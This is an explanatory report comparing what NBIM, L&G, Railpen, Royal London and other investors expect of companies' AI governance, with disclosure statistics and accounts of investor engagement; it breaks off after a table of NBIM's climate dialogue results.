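# What large investors expect of companies on responsible AI: Norges Bank Investment Management and European asset managers

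## The investors, their documents and the PRI

Since 2023 several large investors have published texts on how the companies they invest in should build and use artificial intelligence responsibly. The best known comes from Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), which runs Norway's oil fund and owns shares in most of the world's big technology companies. British and other European investors have published similar texts, as have a few American pension funds. None of these texts is legally binding. They matter because the investors are shareholders, who can question a company's directors and vote on whether they stay on the board.

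An asset owner is an institution that holds capital for beneficiaries, such as a pension fund or a sovereign wealth fund (a pool of savings owned by a state). An asset manager invests capital on an owner's behalf, usually for a fee and for many clients. The two categories overlap in practice. Railpen, which manages the pensions of British railway workers, behaves much like an owner. L&G and Royal London Asset Management are the investment arms of British insurance groups and also take outside clients. NBIM is a manager with one client, the Norwegian state.

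Stewardship is an investor's use of its position as owner to influence companies, chiefly by meeting with them and voting at their annual meetings. Investors call their meetings with companies and letters to them "engagement", though NBIM prefers "dialogue". An expectation document is a public text that sets out how an investor wants companies to handle an issue such as climate change, tax or AI. An investor with thousands of holdings cannot explain its views to each company separately, and a company that has read the document knows roughly what questions to expect. NBIM similarly says in its report on responsible investment in 2025 that its public positions convey its views to the wider market and "ensure predictability for the companies we invest in".

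### Norway's oil fund and its technology shares

The fund's formal name is the Government Pension Fund Global, though it pays no pensions. It invests Norway's oil and gas revenue entirely abroad, for present and future generations. NBIM's *The investments* (2026), the fund's half-year report, describes how the fund is governed. Parliament wrote the legal framework. The Ministry of Finance has formal responsibility and has placed the money with Norges Bank, the central bank, whose executive board has delegated daily management to NBIM.

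The ministry's mandate sets one objective, the highest possible return at acceptable risk. NBIM says that, within that objective, the mandate also requires it to be transparent and to follow internationally recognised standards for responsible investment. Anything NBIM asks of companies about AI therefore has to make sense as a way of protecting returns.

The fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, according to *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026), a report by Norway's public broadcaster, NRK. That was 670 billion less than three months earlier. *The world's largest sovereign fund has cut stakes in U.S. bigtechs* (Zakomoldina, 2026) put the fund at $2.2 trillion at the end of 2025, when it held about 21,300 billion kroner.

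The fund owns shares in about 7,100 companies and, on average, 1.5 percent of every listed company in the world, according to NBIM's *The fund* (2017). NBIM has kept this web page up to date, and it also ranks the largest holdings. The latest values are for 30 June 2026. The right-hand column below shows each holding as a share of the fund's 16,358 billion kroner of equities, as given in the half-year report.

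| Company | Holding (billion kroner) | Share of the fund's equities |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 612 | 3.7% |
| Apple | 522 | 3.2% |
| Alphabet | 499 | 3.1% |
| Microsoft | 347 | 2.1% |
| Amazon | 315 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 169 | 1.0% |

Together the six make up about 15 percent of the fund's shares by value. Five of them are among its ten largest shareholdings, and Meta ranks eleventh. The other five companies in the top ten (TSMC, Broadcom, Samsung, ASML and SK hynix) all make chips or chipmaking equipment. NBIM therefore has a very large financial stake in AI and in how companies handle it.

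Norges Bank Investment Management still holds only a small share of any one company. Zakomoldina puts its stake in both Nvidia and Microsoft at 1.26 percent at the end of 2025, slightly lower than six months earlier. A stake of that size is large enough to get a meeting but far too small to decide a vote.

NBIM also cannot easily divest from a company. The finance ministry measures the fund against a benchmark index, and NBIM may depart from it only within limits. For shares, the benchmark is the FTSE Global All Cap, which covers companies of all sizes across the world, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported in February 2026. NBIM therefore holds Nvidia more or less regardless of what it thinks of the company's AI governance, and its main ways to exert pressure are talking to the company and voting. It joins some investor coalitions but does not work with other investors on votes or investment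 decisions.

### The status of the August 2023 text

NBIM published its AI text, *Responsible artificial intelligence*, on 15 August 2023, the Tuesday given in *Norway sovereign wealth fund warns of AI risks* (2023), a Reuters story carried by The Star that Thursday. The text bears the names of Nicolai Tangen, the chief executive, Carine Smith Ihenacho, the chief governance and compliance officer, and NBIM's corporate governance team. Their financial argument is that a long-term investor spread across the whole market will gain from comprehensive regulation of AI, because it can make innovation safer and markets more predictable. They treat responsible conduct by companies as a necessary complement to regulation, and ask for it under three headings: board accountability, transparency and explainability, and risk management.

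NBIM calls this text a "view" and files it on its website under news and insights. Its formal expectation documents, a series it began in 2008, have their own page in the responsible investment section. In June 2026 NBIM's *Expectation documents* listed eight, none of them on AI. The eight cover climate change, nature, human rights, children's rights, workforce management, corruption, tax and consumer interests.

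Few people outside NBIM distinguish between its views and its formal expectation documents. Two weeks after NBIM published its view on AI, Morrison (2023), in *Norges Bank Articulates Responsible AI Expectations*, summarised it for American governance professionals as a set of expectations. That is fair in the ordinary sense of the word, because NBIM does tell companies what they should do. But by NBIM's own labels, it has no formal expectation document on AI.

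The gap is narrower than it looks, because NBIM issued the view alongside a formal expectation document, *Consumer interests*, that covers some of the same topics. *Consumer interests* refers readers to the AI view and also has a passage on AI, which includes policies for data and AI, human oversight and control, and additional controls where an AI system could do particularly severe harm. The core of the AI view therefore applies to a bank or a social media company through a formal expectation document, but to a company that sells only to other businesses mainly through the view itself.

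Tangen and Smith Ihenacho wrote in 2023 that NBIM's approach was likely to evolve. There is little sign that the text has changed since then. In July 2026 the page still carried the same names and no note of a revision. NBIM did publish a new version of its consumer document, *Consumer interests* (2024), which adds animal welfare and a mention of excessive antibiotics but leaves the AI demands unchanged. It has also reorganised the series. The 2024 version listed separate documents on biodiversity, water and oceans, but on the 2026 list "nature" has replaced all three, and AI still has no document of its own.

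### The other investors

L&G set out its expectations in October 2023, in an autumn update from its chief investment officer. Railpen included AI in its 2025 voting policy, published in October 2024. In August 2025 it published a framework for judging companies, *Achieving effective AI governance*, written with the consultancy Chronos Sustainability. A second framework, *Navigating AI*, followed on 9 September 2026. Royal London Asset Management published its text in 2026. NBIM and L&G address companies, whereas Railpen wrote its first framework to help other investors assess the companies they hold.

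How common are such texts? The best count comes from Sodali, a consultancy that advises listed companies on governance and on dealing with their shareholders. Sodali's *Investor Expectations and Company Disclosures on Governance of AI* (2026), published in August, covers 65 major investment managers. Of these, 26 set out explicit expectations on AI governance in voting guidelines or position papers. Another 15 had no such text but described AI-related engagement in their stewardship reports. That leaves 24, more than a third, in neither group. (A firm that sells governance advice has some interest in boards believing that investors are watching, but the numbers themselves are not especially flattering to investors.)

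Half a year earlier, the managers of the largest US funds had no public framework for AI risk, according to Majority Action's *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), a February brief from a US shareholder advocacy group. None of the 25 largest US asset managers or the 25 largest US public pension funds mentioned AI in its voting policy. The exceptions were smaller funds in San Francisco and Vermont. This is compatible with Sodali's finding if most of Sodali's 26 are outside the United States or are not among the largest US investors, but Sodali gives no breakdown by country.

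Majority Action attributes the difference to law and politics. American investors face narrower readings of fiduciary duty (the obligation to act in the client's interest) and hostile scrutiny of anything that looks like environmental or social investing. In Europe, the EU's AI Act has made part of corporate AI governance a matter of legal compliance, so investors can ask about it as an ordinary business risk. This explanation is plausible, but the brief does not test it. The brief describes early movers and is not meant as a full survey.

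### The Principles for Responsible Investment

The PRI is a UN-supported network of investors, founded in 2006. Its signatories commit to six principles, including taking environmental, social and governance issues into account when they invest, being active owners, and seeking disclosure from companies. The principles do not mention AI. The network's advice on applying them to AI includes a 2026 blog post for investors who do not know where to begin, by Abrams, its head of human rights, social and governance issues.

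Abrams's main move is to fold AI into subjects that PRI signatories already work on: human rights, climate, nature and governance. Under human rights, for instance, the post cites the collective action that a US federal court certified in May 2025 against Workday, a maker of personnel software, over claims that its screening tools disadvantaged applicants over 40. Under climate it cites Google's emissions, about 51 percent above their 2019 level, with the energy demand of AI as a main contributor. Abrams then suggests eight early steps for an investor dealing with a company:

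- find out which AI systems the company actually uses;
- establish who on the board oversees AI and answers for it;
- assess how the company identifies, monitors and escalates AI risks;
- check whether it is ready for AI rules in the places where it operates;
- review its human rights due diligence, including effects on workers, on people whose data it holds and on communities;
- understand its environmental impacts, above all the energy and water that AI infrastructure consumes;
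- ask for openness about uses of AI, safeguards and reporting;
- make sure that it vets its technology suppliers and keeps those checks current.

Most of this is similar to NBIM's view, except for the step on energy and water. None of NBIM's three headings includes a demand about either.

According to a disclaimer at the foot of the post, PRI bloggers write in an individual capacity, their posts do not necessarily represent the PRI's view, and naming an investor as an example is not an endorsement. Abrams also mentions a working group of signatories that will help inform the PRI's current and future work on AI. The PRI returned to the subject in a webinar on 16 June 2026, which it advertised as a discussion of AI governance at companies outside the technology sector (PRI, 2026).

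NBIM published its view in August 2023, and Railpen had AI in its voting policy by October 2024. Both came before the network's guidance in Abrams's 2026 post, so the post did not prompt NBIM to write its view. Abrams cites the two investors, along with Nuveen, Scottish Widows and TD Asset Management, as examples of signatories already putting responsible investment into practice.

Abrams's one-line description of the NBIM text is also rather loose. According to the post, NBIM treats AI as a "systemic risk and opportunity" that affects long-run returns, and compares it with other large operational risks to explain what governance companies must show. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho write of "severe and uncharted risks" and of effects on society at large, but neither their argument for caring about AI nor their three sets of demands uses the word "systemic", which in finance means a risk to the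 whole market that diversifying cannot remove. They come close to the idea, since they argue as a diversified owner with a stake in good regulation. They don't make the comparison with other operational risks either, and instead ask for governance in proportion to a company's own exposure and business model. Railpen is a better example of an investor that treats AI as a danger to the wider system, because its voting policy, as Majority Action quotes it, lists misinformation, emissions and job losses among the harms.

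NBIM and the PRI share a set of intergovernmental standards. Two long predate the present interest in AI. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), companies are responsible for respecting human rights and should carry out due diligence, a continuing process of finding, preventing and reporting harm linked to their business. The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, recommendations from governments to companies, apply due diligence to matters such as the environment and consumer protection. The other two, the OECD's AI Principles (2019) and UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021), deal with AI directly. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho name all four as standards for companies to build on. Abrams presents the eight steps as an extension of OECD and UNESCO frameworks and recommends a UN tool for assessing human rights risks at technology companies.

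NBIM's mandate requires it to follow recognised standards such as these, and they may soon bind it more tightly. According to LO (2026), the Norwegian trade union confederation, Finance Minister Jens Stoltenberg has stressed that the fund's new ethical framework, due from 2027, must be based on the UN Guiding Principles and the OECD Guidelines. In 2026 the OECD also published due diligence guidance specifically for AI, which is on Abrams's reading list. NBIM's view was published three years earlier, so it refers companies to the general guidelines.

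## What the documents ask of company boards

NBIM holds the board of directors accountable for how a company develops and uses AI. The other investors agree, but they differ on how much a board has to know, who should check its work, and whether their expectations should cover AI's use of energy and water.

### NBIM's three elements

Tangen and Smith Ihenacho say the board should balance the competitive use of a new technology against its risks, including risks to people outside the company. To do this, it needs expertise and resources in proportion to the company's risk exposure and business model. It should also oversee the company's AI policies, which should fit the company's uses of AI, draw on the tools of its sector and change as the risks change. The board should oversee the company's culture too, so that staff across the business put the policies into practice. NBIM does not explain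 how a board would find out whether staff follow the policies.

Smith Ihenacho said more about expertise in an August 2024 Reuters interview, which the Cyprus Mail carried. She said boards had a lot to learn, but NBIM was not asking each of them to recruit an AI expert. It wanted the board as a group to understand how the company uses AI and to be able to answer basic questions, such as what the company's policy is, whether it is high risk or low risk, where its customers encounter AI, and whether it is open about that. A shareholder could learn more from asking these questions than from asking whether a board's expertise is "proportionate".

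Under transparency and explainability, NBIM wants companies to be able to explain how the AI systems they develop or use are designed, trained and tested, and how those systems align with "human values and intent". People with a stake in a system should be able to assess its likely effects and understand how accurate and reliable it is. Auditors, regulators and other trusted third parties should get enough information to verify the system and judge its risks. People should be able to tell when they are dealing with an AI system or seeing AI-generated content. When AI contributes to a decision about a person, the company should inform that person and provide a way to seek a remedy.

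Risk management should cover a system's limits and the consequences if it fails. Systems that could do particularly severe harm need additional controls. Humans must keep effective oversight, and the company must protect privacy and security and guard against discrimination, misinformation and deception. The most demanding item is independent verification, which NBIM wants for AI systems, guidelines and risk processes, followed by regular audits. NBIM does not say who should carry out these checks or against what standard.

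These expectations apply to any company that uses AI, but NBIM places "a particular responsibility" on those that develop or own AI systems. It especially encourages those companies to engage constructively and openly with regulators and standard setters. NBIM hopes that regulation will settle who is liable when AI causes harm and set clear safety standards, and it notes that many experts and companies favour an international oversight body. Without the request to engage, a technology company could meet every other demand while lobbying against the rules NBIM expects will protect its returns.

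### L&G, Railpen and Royal London

L&G is more concrete about the board in *Active ownership* (2024), the stewardship report its investment arm published under its earlier name, LGIM. L&G says a company should name a director or committee accountable for AI risk and strategy, and educate the board at least once a year about the AI risks specific to its business. The company should also assess the safety of its products throughout the business cycle, including human rights, input data and the clients who use the outputs.

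L&G asks for less than NBIM on third-party assessments. It says companies exposed to high-risk systems "should consider" them, so a board could meet this expectation by considering one and deciding against it. L&G also defines an explainable system more narrowly than NBIM, as one whose inputs, processes and outputs the board and the relevant business functions can describe. Like NBIM, L&G looks more closely at companies that make AI than at companies that use it, because it expects the makers to carry more of the liability.

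Railpen's 2025 framework first sorts companies by how much AI matters to them. AI has low significance for a company that uses off-the-shelf tools in one or a few supporting functions. It has medium significance for a company that customises AI to some extent and uses it in several supporting functions, such as marketing and administration. It has high significance for a company that develops AI, customises it extensively, or uses it in its core business or in any high-risk process.

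Companies in the upper two groups need senior oversight of AI risks, training for the board or senior leadership, an annual review that goes to the board, and a public policy on AI. High-significance companies should also have oversight by the board itself, a director with AI expertise, a committee that coordinates AI use, and a dedicated budget. Smith Ihenacho did not ask for a director with AI expertise. Railpen's suggested questions for company meetings are less strict about this. If nobody on the board or in senior management has the expertise, the investor should ask how the company makes up for it.

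In its 2025 voting policy, which Majority Action quotes, Railpen also asks boards to consider a separate committee for AI, cybersecurity and other technology. The committee should include directors with relevant experience or have access to outside experts. Railpen expects companies to answer for social and environmental effects across the whole AI value chain, from suppliers to end users, because it is a "universal owner" with holdings spread across the economy. If one company profits from an AI system that damages others, Railpen's members may lose more from the damage than they gain from the profits.

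Railpen's *Global Voting Policy 2026* (2026) builds on the 2025 framework to clarify how Railpen expects companies to govern AI and disclose what they do.

The newest and most detailed list is Royal London Asset Management's *Sustainable and Ethical AI Investor Expectations* (2026). It makes separate demands of developers, which build AI systems, and deployers, which use them, and it gives the environment equal weight with ethics. It asks developers to aim for net-zero emissions from their electricity by 2040 or sooner and to match all the power their AI uses with carbon-free energy, hour by hour. It also asks them to report how efficiently their data centres use energy and water, and to build them with low-carbon steel and cement. Deployers have less control over this, so Royal London asks them to press their AI suppliers and to include AI in their own climate targets.

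Royal London's ethical demands are closer to those of the other investors. Both groups of companies should publish principles, give the board oversight of AI risks, set up an ethics or risk committee and assess effects on human rights. They should also show that they follow several recognised standards in practice. Royal London names the EU's AI Act, the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Job losses are not yet a core part of its expectations, but it intends to look at them more closely.

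| | NBIM | L&G | Railpen | Royal London |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | The whole board | A named director or committee | The board, at high-significance companies | The board, with an ethics or risk committee |
| Directors' knowledge | In proportion to exposure | Education at least yearly | Training, plus one expert at high-significance companies | No specific demand |
| Outside checks | Independent verification and regular audits | Consider them for high-risk systems | Audits at high-significance companies | Evidence of following recognised standards |
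| Environment | No specific demand | No specific demand | Effects across the value chain | Targets for emissions, energy and water |

### An insurer that prices claims with a model

Suppose a listed insurer licenses a model that reads each claim and proposes how much to pay. An employee can change the amount but rarely does.

If an insurer uses a model to help set claim payments, NBIM would first expect its board to recognise that the exposure is high, since paying claims is the core of the business and a wrong figure hurts a customer directly. The directors would need to know enough to question the managers who run the model. The company should tell customers that a model helped set their payment and explain how to contest it. It should also find out where the model does badly, perhaps on unusual claims or on types of customer that were rare in its training data, and have someone independent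 verify the results. NBIM's heavier duty would apply if the insurer had built or owned the model, but probably not if it only licensed it.

L&G would expect the insurer to put a named director or committee in charge, brief the board every year, and, if the model counts as high-risk, describe how it limits the danger. It is unclear whether L&G had insurers in mind, because LGIM (2024) described the list in a press release as expectations of technology companies. But the stewardship report covers companies that use AI as well as those that make it, so the insurer is probably in scope but subject to less scrutiny.

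Railpen would clearly place the insurer in its high-significance group, because an AI model is central to the business. Railpen also names finance, along with IT and healthcare, as a sector where AI matters most. The insurer would need an AI expert on its board, audits of how it identifies and manages AI risks, a complaints channel that customers can easily use, and prompt disclosure when something goes wrong.

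Royal London classes the insurer as a deployer. It expects the insurer to keep an up-to-date inventory of its AI systems, provide human review of critical or high-risk decisions, test the model for bias, and set a climate target that covers the AI it buys. Royal London's own example of bias testing is a bank checking a loan-approval algorithm for discriminatory outcomes. The numbered list for deployers has no item on transparency, but the explanatory pages that follow include the expectation that customers can question or appeal a decision.

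Outsiders can verify only part of this. A shareholder can look in the annual report for the responsible committee, a policy, a director with a background in AI, and a climate target. A customer can see whether the letter about a claim mentions the model and explains how to appeal. But neither can see whether the directors learned anything from their yearly briefing, whether the bias test was any good, or whether the employee who approves the payments thinks about them first. An independent audit could check some of this, but none of the four investors explicitly asks companies to publish one.

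Human review is the hardest of these to judge from outside, as a case in Railpen's framework shows. UnitedHealthcare and Humana, two large American health insurers, face a class action over an algorithm they allegedly used to deny care to elderly patients and end their cover early. The plaintiffs also say the insurers pressed clinicians to follow the algorithm over their own judgement. If so, humans were involved throughout, and a policy of human oversight would have looked satisfactory on paper.

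Most customers who appealed against a denial won, which Railpen takes as a sign that the decisions were not accurate or robust enough to defend. That inference needs some care, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. None of the four investors asks insurers to publish the share of decisions they reverse on appeal. Insurers could easily do so, and the figure would still reveal more about the model than another statement of principles.

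### Where the demands are vague

NBIM asks for "proportionate" board expertise, due diligence and risk management, but sets no threshold for any of them. For example, it does not say how exposed a company must be before it needs a dedicated committee. The insurer's board could decide that one briefing a year is proportionate, and a shareholder who disagreed could not use NBIM's text to prove the board wrong.

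It is reasonable to keep these expectations general. NBIM owns shares in thousands of companies, and a rule that suits Nvidia would not suit a small property company. AI also changes quickly, and both NBIM and L&G expect to revise their views. Companies can also follow a detailed rule superficially, for instance by appointing a director with AI on their CV and changing nothing else.

Glenn Davis of the Council of Institutional Investors, an American association, similarly warns in MSCI's *Enhancing AI Governance* that reserving board seats for specialists has trade-offs. A board could instead educate all its members, have an independent AI expert report to it regularly, or combine these approaches.

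This argument is persuasive on who should sit on a board, but less so on audits and disclosure, where a company can conclude that whatever it already does is proportionate. Railpen shows that an investor can be flexible and still say roughly what it expects. Its voting policy uses almost the same wording as NBIM's, but its framework adds three levels of significance, with criteria that an outsider can apply, and allows companies to phase in the demands as they mature.

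The phrase "human values and intent" raises a different problem. A company can explain how it designed, trained and tested a model largely by keeping good records or getting them from its supplier, but to explain how the model aligns with human values, it first has to decide whose values count. For example, a claims model that keeps payments low may match the insurer's intentions but not its customers'.

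Current methods cannot fully show why a complex model behaves as it does. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho acknowledge that explainability becomes a challenge as models grow more complex. According to Railpen's framework, the larger and more complex a deep-learning system is, the harder it is to trace where a particular output came from. In June 2026 Royal London Asset Management still listed opaque "black box" decisions among the key risks of AI. A company can test its model on thousands of cases and publish the results, but good results do not guarantee that the model will behave well in cases the company did not test.

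Taken literally, NBIM asks for more than any company can deliver with a complex model, so it is more sensible to read it as asking for test results and a frank account of the model's limits. L&G's narrower definition is achievable but may be too easy to meet. The insurer's directors could describe the claims model's inputs and outputs without knowing why it offered one customer less than another. Royal London asks developers for something more practical, a "service card" for each AI system that sets out its main risks, its limitations and the uses it is not meant for.

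### How far companies comply

LGIM admitted at the outset that it would struggle to tell whether companies were meeting its expectations, because they disclosed so little. Most of the evidence since then also comes from disclosures, so it shows what companies say they do. A company that discloses nothing may still have good controls.

Investors often quote a rather old analysis of US companies by ISS-Corporate, a governance consultancy. It found that 15 percent of companies in the S&P 500 index disclosed some form of board oversight of AI in their proxy statements, the documents that shareholders receive before a vote. Only 1.6 percent explicitly gave responsibility to the full board or a committee. *Breaking the black box*, a Responsible Investor comment piece setting out the approach of the pension provider Scottish Widows, repeats both figures.

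They probably date from 2023 or earlier, since the law firm Freshfields reports that 11 percent of S&P 500 companies had expressly assigned AI oversight in this way in 2024. Disclosure about AI in general has grown much faster, from 12 percent of S&P 500 companies in 2023 to 72 percent in 2025 (Fowler, 2026, *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice*).

Sodali reviewed Britain's 30 largest FTSE-listed companies in 2026. About two-thirds reported that the board had discussed what AI means for strategy, and a similar share mentioned that a committee was involved, usually the existing audit or risk committee. Roughly six in ten indicated that they had an AI policy, though few gave enough detail for an investor to judge it. Only 13 mentioned AI training for the board, which L&G wants every year, and only four discussed whether their directors had relevant skills. Smaller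 companies, which usually have fewer resources, are unlikely to do better.

The broadest data come from Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), which covers 2,972 companies worldwide. The researchers used a language model to search each company's public documents for explicit evidence, checked at least a tenth of the sample by hand, and invited the companies to correct and add to the results. The proportions below are of all companies in the sample.

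| What companies report | Share |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| Any impact assessment for AI | 28% |
| Ability to trace ethical effects to someone responsible | 15.4% |
| Following a recognised AI governance framework | 13% |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| An assessment of effects on human rights | 7% |
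| A formal register of AI models | 2.7% |

Companies report top-level governance structures far more often than the controls beneath them. Part of the gap may arise because companies have more reason to publicise a board committee than an internal register. But investors such as NBIM and Royal London explicitly ask for human oversight, so a company with a human oversight policy would have little reason to hide it.

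Disclosure also varied with company size. Companies worth $50 billion or more were nearly twice as likely to report an AI strategy as those worth less than $2 billion. Among the larger companies, 16.4 percent reported independent resources for AI ethics, compared with 6 percent of the smallest. This partly supports NBIM's insistence on proportion, because small companies have fewer people to do the work.

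Financial firms, like the insurer in the example, make up 31 percent of the companies with a model register, more than any other sector. But that is only about 25 of the 192 financial firms in the sample, so shareholders in most of them could not confirm from public documents that the company keeps a full list of its models.

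## How investors raise AI with companies

If an annual report doesn't show whether a company keeps a register of its AI models, a shareholder can ask the company directly. Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) reports on its web page about dialogue that it held 3,198 meetings with 1,341 companies in 2025. The meetings are private, so outsiders know about them mostly from what investors choose to publish.

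### From a document to a dialogue

Companies ask for many of these meetings themselves, often to discuss executive pay before an annual meeting. When Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) wants to raise a subject of its own, it usually picks a group of companies in an industry exposed to the risk. According to its *Responsible investment 2024*, NBIM considers how much the issue matters to the business and its own chances of influencing the company, which depend partly on the size of its holding and on earlier contact.

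NBIM then sets one or more of four types of objective for each company. An "understand" objective might be to learn how a company plans to recruit and keep staff. A "convey" objective might be to explain NBIM's view on the chief executive's pay, and a "relate" objective might be to meet an incoming chair. An "impact" objective is a change NBIM wants the company to make, such as assessing its effects on human rights. Only "impact" objectives require the company to do anything differently, so NBIM can achieve a "convey" objective even if the board ignores its view.

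NBIM may meet directors, senior managers or specialists. Its staff then record whether each objective has been achieved, partly achieved or not achieved, or whether it is too early to say, and NBIM publishes the totals. For example, NBIM's *Ansvarlig forvaltning 2024*, a set of slides in Norwegian, gives totals for its dialogue with 38 companies in areas of conflict: 80 objectives achieved, 44 partly achieved, 24 not achieved and 39 too early to assess. Readers cannot tell from these totals which companies responded or what NBIM had asked them to do.

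Norges Bank Investment Management's *Sustainability due diligence* explains that if a dialogue fails, NBIM can write formally to the board, vote against directors or, if the financial risk is serious enough, consider selling the shares.

NBIM also contacts companies when something goes wrong. It monitors news about its holdings every day, and in 2024 it counted 48 dialogues prompted by incidents, up from 29 the year before. It usually starts by asking for the company's account of what happened, then explains what it expects and may ask how the company manages the risk. This procedure would suit a serious failure of an AI system. NBIM's published examples for 2024 include data privacy and user safety, and Lyft is one of the companies, but NBIM presents none of the examples as an AI case.

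### NBIM's AI dialogues since 2023

Smith Ihenacho said in The Star's *Norway wealth fund to firms* (2023) that NBIM had discussed AI with the large US technology companies it owned shares in before it published its view on the subject in August 2023. She welcomed the voluntary commitments that American AI companies had made to the White House a month earlier, but thought more was needed and investors could help fill the gap until proper regulation arrived.

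Norges Bank Investment Management discussed AI in 631 company meetings in 2023, almost one in five of its meetings that year, compared with 177 in 2022 and 120 in 2020, according to its *Ansvarlig forvaltning 2023* (2024). The count includes any meeting where AI came up, so a conversation about demand for Nvidia's chips presumably counts as much as one about human oversight. More discussion of AI was also to be expected after ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

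NBIM sent its view on responsible AI to the boards of 60 of its largest holdings in 2023 and chose three priorities for its meetings with companies: harm to children in digital environments, AI in healthcare, and board oversight at companies that develop AI models (Norges Bank Investment Management, 2024). It also joined an OECD expert group on AI risk and a World Economic Forum project on how investors should handle AI.

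By 2024 two of the three priorities had become dialogues. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Thematic dialogues in 2024* lists one with 15 technology and consumer companies and one with 11 pharmaceutical and health services companies, both still under way. The first group included both developers and users of AI. Both dialogues aimed to convey NBIM's view, understand how the companies govern AI and manage its risks, and encourage them to carry out due diligence "as appropriate". In NBIM's terms, the first two aims are "convey" and "understand" objectives. The third comes closest to "impact", but it gives companies wide discretion.

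NBIM does not name any of the 26 companies in its account of the two dialogues. It charts progress for the technology and consumer group by number of objectives, without separating the four types of objective. A high total of achieved objectives could therefore mean mainly that NBIM had explained its view and listened to the answers.

In 2024, NBIM concluded a dialogue with 13 telecommunications companies on child safety online. NBIM's stated aims for the dialogue concerned children's rights in general and made no reference to AI. NBIM also worked with UNICEF on guidance, published in 2025, for companies reporting on how they affect children in the digital world.

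Evidence of Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) raising AI with companies stops after 2024. Its report on 2025 names no dialogue with companies about AI and discusses the technology mainly as a tool for NBIM's own staff. Large language models now screen every company on the day it enters the fund's equity portfolio for signs of problems such as forced labour or fraud. In several cases, NBIM sold the shares before other investors reacted. This is a substantial use of AI, but it does not address how the companies themselves govern the technology.

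NBIM's annual tables of meeting topics also do not show how often it raised AI, because none of the tables for 2023, 2024 and 2025 has a row for it. Meetings on data privacy, perhaps the nearest topic, fell from 50 to 25 and then to 16. NBIM may have recorded AI under other headings, such as "other governance topics", so an outsider cannot tell whether it raised AI more or less often after 2023. Overall, it raised governance and sustainability at 1,498 meetings in 2025, down from 1,986 in 2024.

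NBIM has also changed how it sorts its dialogues. The 2024 report had a category for dialogues on particular themes, including AI. By July 2026, NBIM's main web page on dialogue listed four targeted types (strategic board, net zero, risk-based and ethical) and did not mention themes or AI. The two AI dialogues may have ended, or NBIM may have moved them into the risk-based category, but neither its 2025 report nor the web page shows what happened to them.

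### What other investors ask

Legal & General (L&G) is more open about which companies it talks to. On its web page *Governance*, L&G reports that in 2024 it continued to engage with Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, which it calls the four largest US technology firms building AI systems as products. The page lists subjects L&G cares about, such as board accountability and risk assessment, but gives no outcome for any of the four companies. Clients can therefore judge L&G's choice of companies, but not whether the talks achieved anything.

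Allianz Global Investors, the fund arm of the German insurer, by contrast describes conversations without naming the companies. According to its *Responsible AI*, the firm first drew up a framework covering governance, risks and opportunities, transparency, environmental impact, the workforce and regulatory compliance. In 2025 it tried the framework on industry leaders before refining it for other companies.

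One of the companies Allianz met was an American financial firm that had talked about a use of AI on its earnings calls but not about how it approves such projects. In the meeting, Allianz went through the whole approval process, including which decisions the firm reserves for humans. Another was a European software company with two bodies overseeing responsible AI, an internal working group and an outside advisory panel. Allianz asked how the two work together and encouraged the company to report more about them. The company "welcomed this feedback", which does not commit it to reporting more.

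Allianz concludes that meetings are the best way to understand a company's AI strategy and that companies' reporting lags well behind their development of AI. The first conclusion is to be expected from a firm that offers active stewardship to its clients. The second is more convincing, since L&G had the same difficulty in 2023 and surveys of company disclosures support it. Private meetings can help fill this gap in reporting for the investors who hold them. Allianz now knows how the financial firm approves AI projects, although the firm's other shareholders may not.

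Majority Action reports that American investors have mostly used their meetings to gather information. CalSTRS, the Californian teachers' pension fund, spoke to executives at 18 companies in 2025 about what AI means for workers in sectors such as retail, restaurants and healthcare. Federated Hermes, an asset manager, goes further. It rates how maturely each company handles AI and uses the rating to decide what to raise. It concentrates on small and medium-sized makers of application software, partly because their managers are easier to reach. It also argues that these companies turn AI models into the products people use, and so decide many of the safeguards.

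The Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical Artificial Intelligence takes on the world's largest technology companies instead. This group of mainly European investors has engaged them since 2022, with Amundi, Fidelity International, Boston Common Asset Management and Candriam as co-leads. Since 2024 it has asked companies to put in place and publish four things:

- ethical principles for developing, deploying or buying AI;
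- strong governance and oversight of AI across the value chain;
- an account of how specific tools and programmes put the principles into practice, down to individual products and services;
- assessments of AI's impact, above all on human rights and in high-risk uses.

The third request is the most useful because almost any company can publish principles, but a general statement is less likely to satisfy investors who ask how those principles affect a particular product. The fourth request is for something that few companies publish, according to data from the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO. Majority Action describes the coalition's method but does not count the companies that have met the requests.

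### Why NBIM votes alone

NBIM's rules would allow it to join a group like this. It already co-leads talks with a mining company in a PRI initiative on human rights. But it stays out of coalitions aimed mainly at policymakers, and its rule against coordinating votes or investment decisions applies in any group it joins.

NBIM states this rule in its 2024 and 2025 annual reports but does not explain it. Securities law is probably part of the reason. In the United States and many other countries, investors who agree to vote together can count as a single shareholder, which may bring extra disclosure duties or trigger takeover rules. The US disclosure threshold is 5 percent of a company's shares, which a few large investors can easily reach together. NBIM also manages money for a state, so a foreign government might see a voting pact as political interference. Sharing questions and views carries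 less legal and political risk.

NBIM probably has less influence on companies when it acts alone. In its work on climate change, it suggests that large companies may respond better partly because several investors press them on the same issue. Because its stakes are small, NBIM needs other shareholders to reach the same conclusion independently.

### Does dialogue change companies?

The best evidence from Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) concerns climate change. Its *2025 Climate Action Plan Close Out* (2025) examines 253 dialogues that NBIM began between October 2021 and July 2025, mostly with heavy emitters. Staff judged 58 percent of the objectives fully or partly achieved, but the results varied greatly by type of objective.

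| Type of objective | Fully or partly achieved | No progress | Too early to assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convey | 83% | 5% | 12% |
| Relate | 66% | 14% | 20% |
| Understand | 60% | 22% | 18% |
| Impact: better disclosure | 26% | 12% | 62% |
| Impact: a new policy or target | 22% | 39% | 40% |

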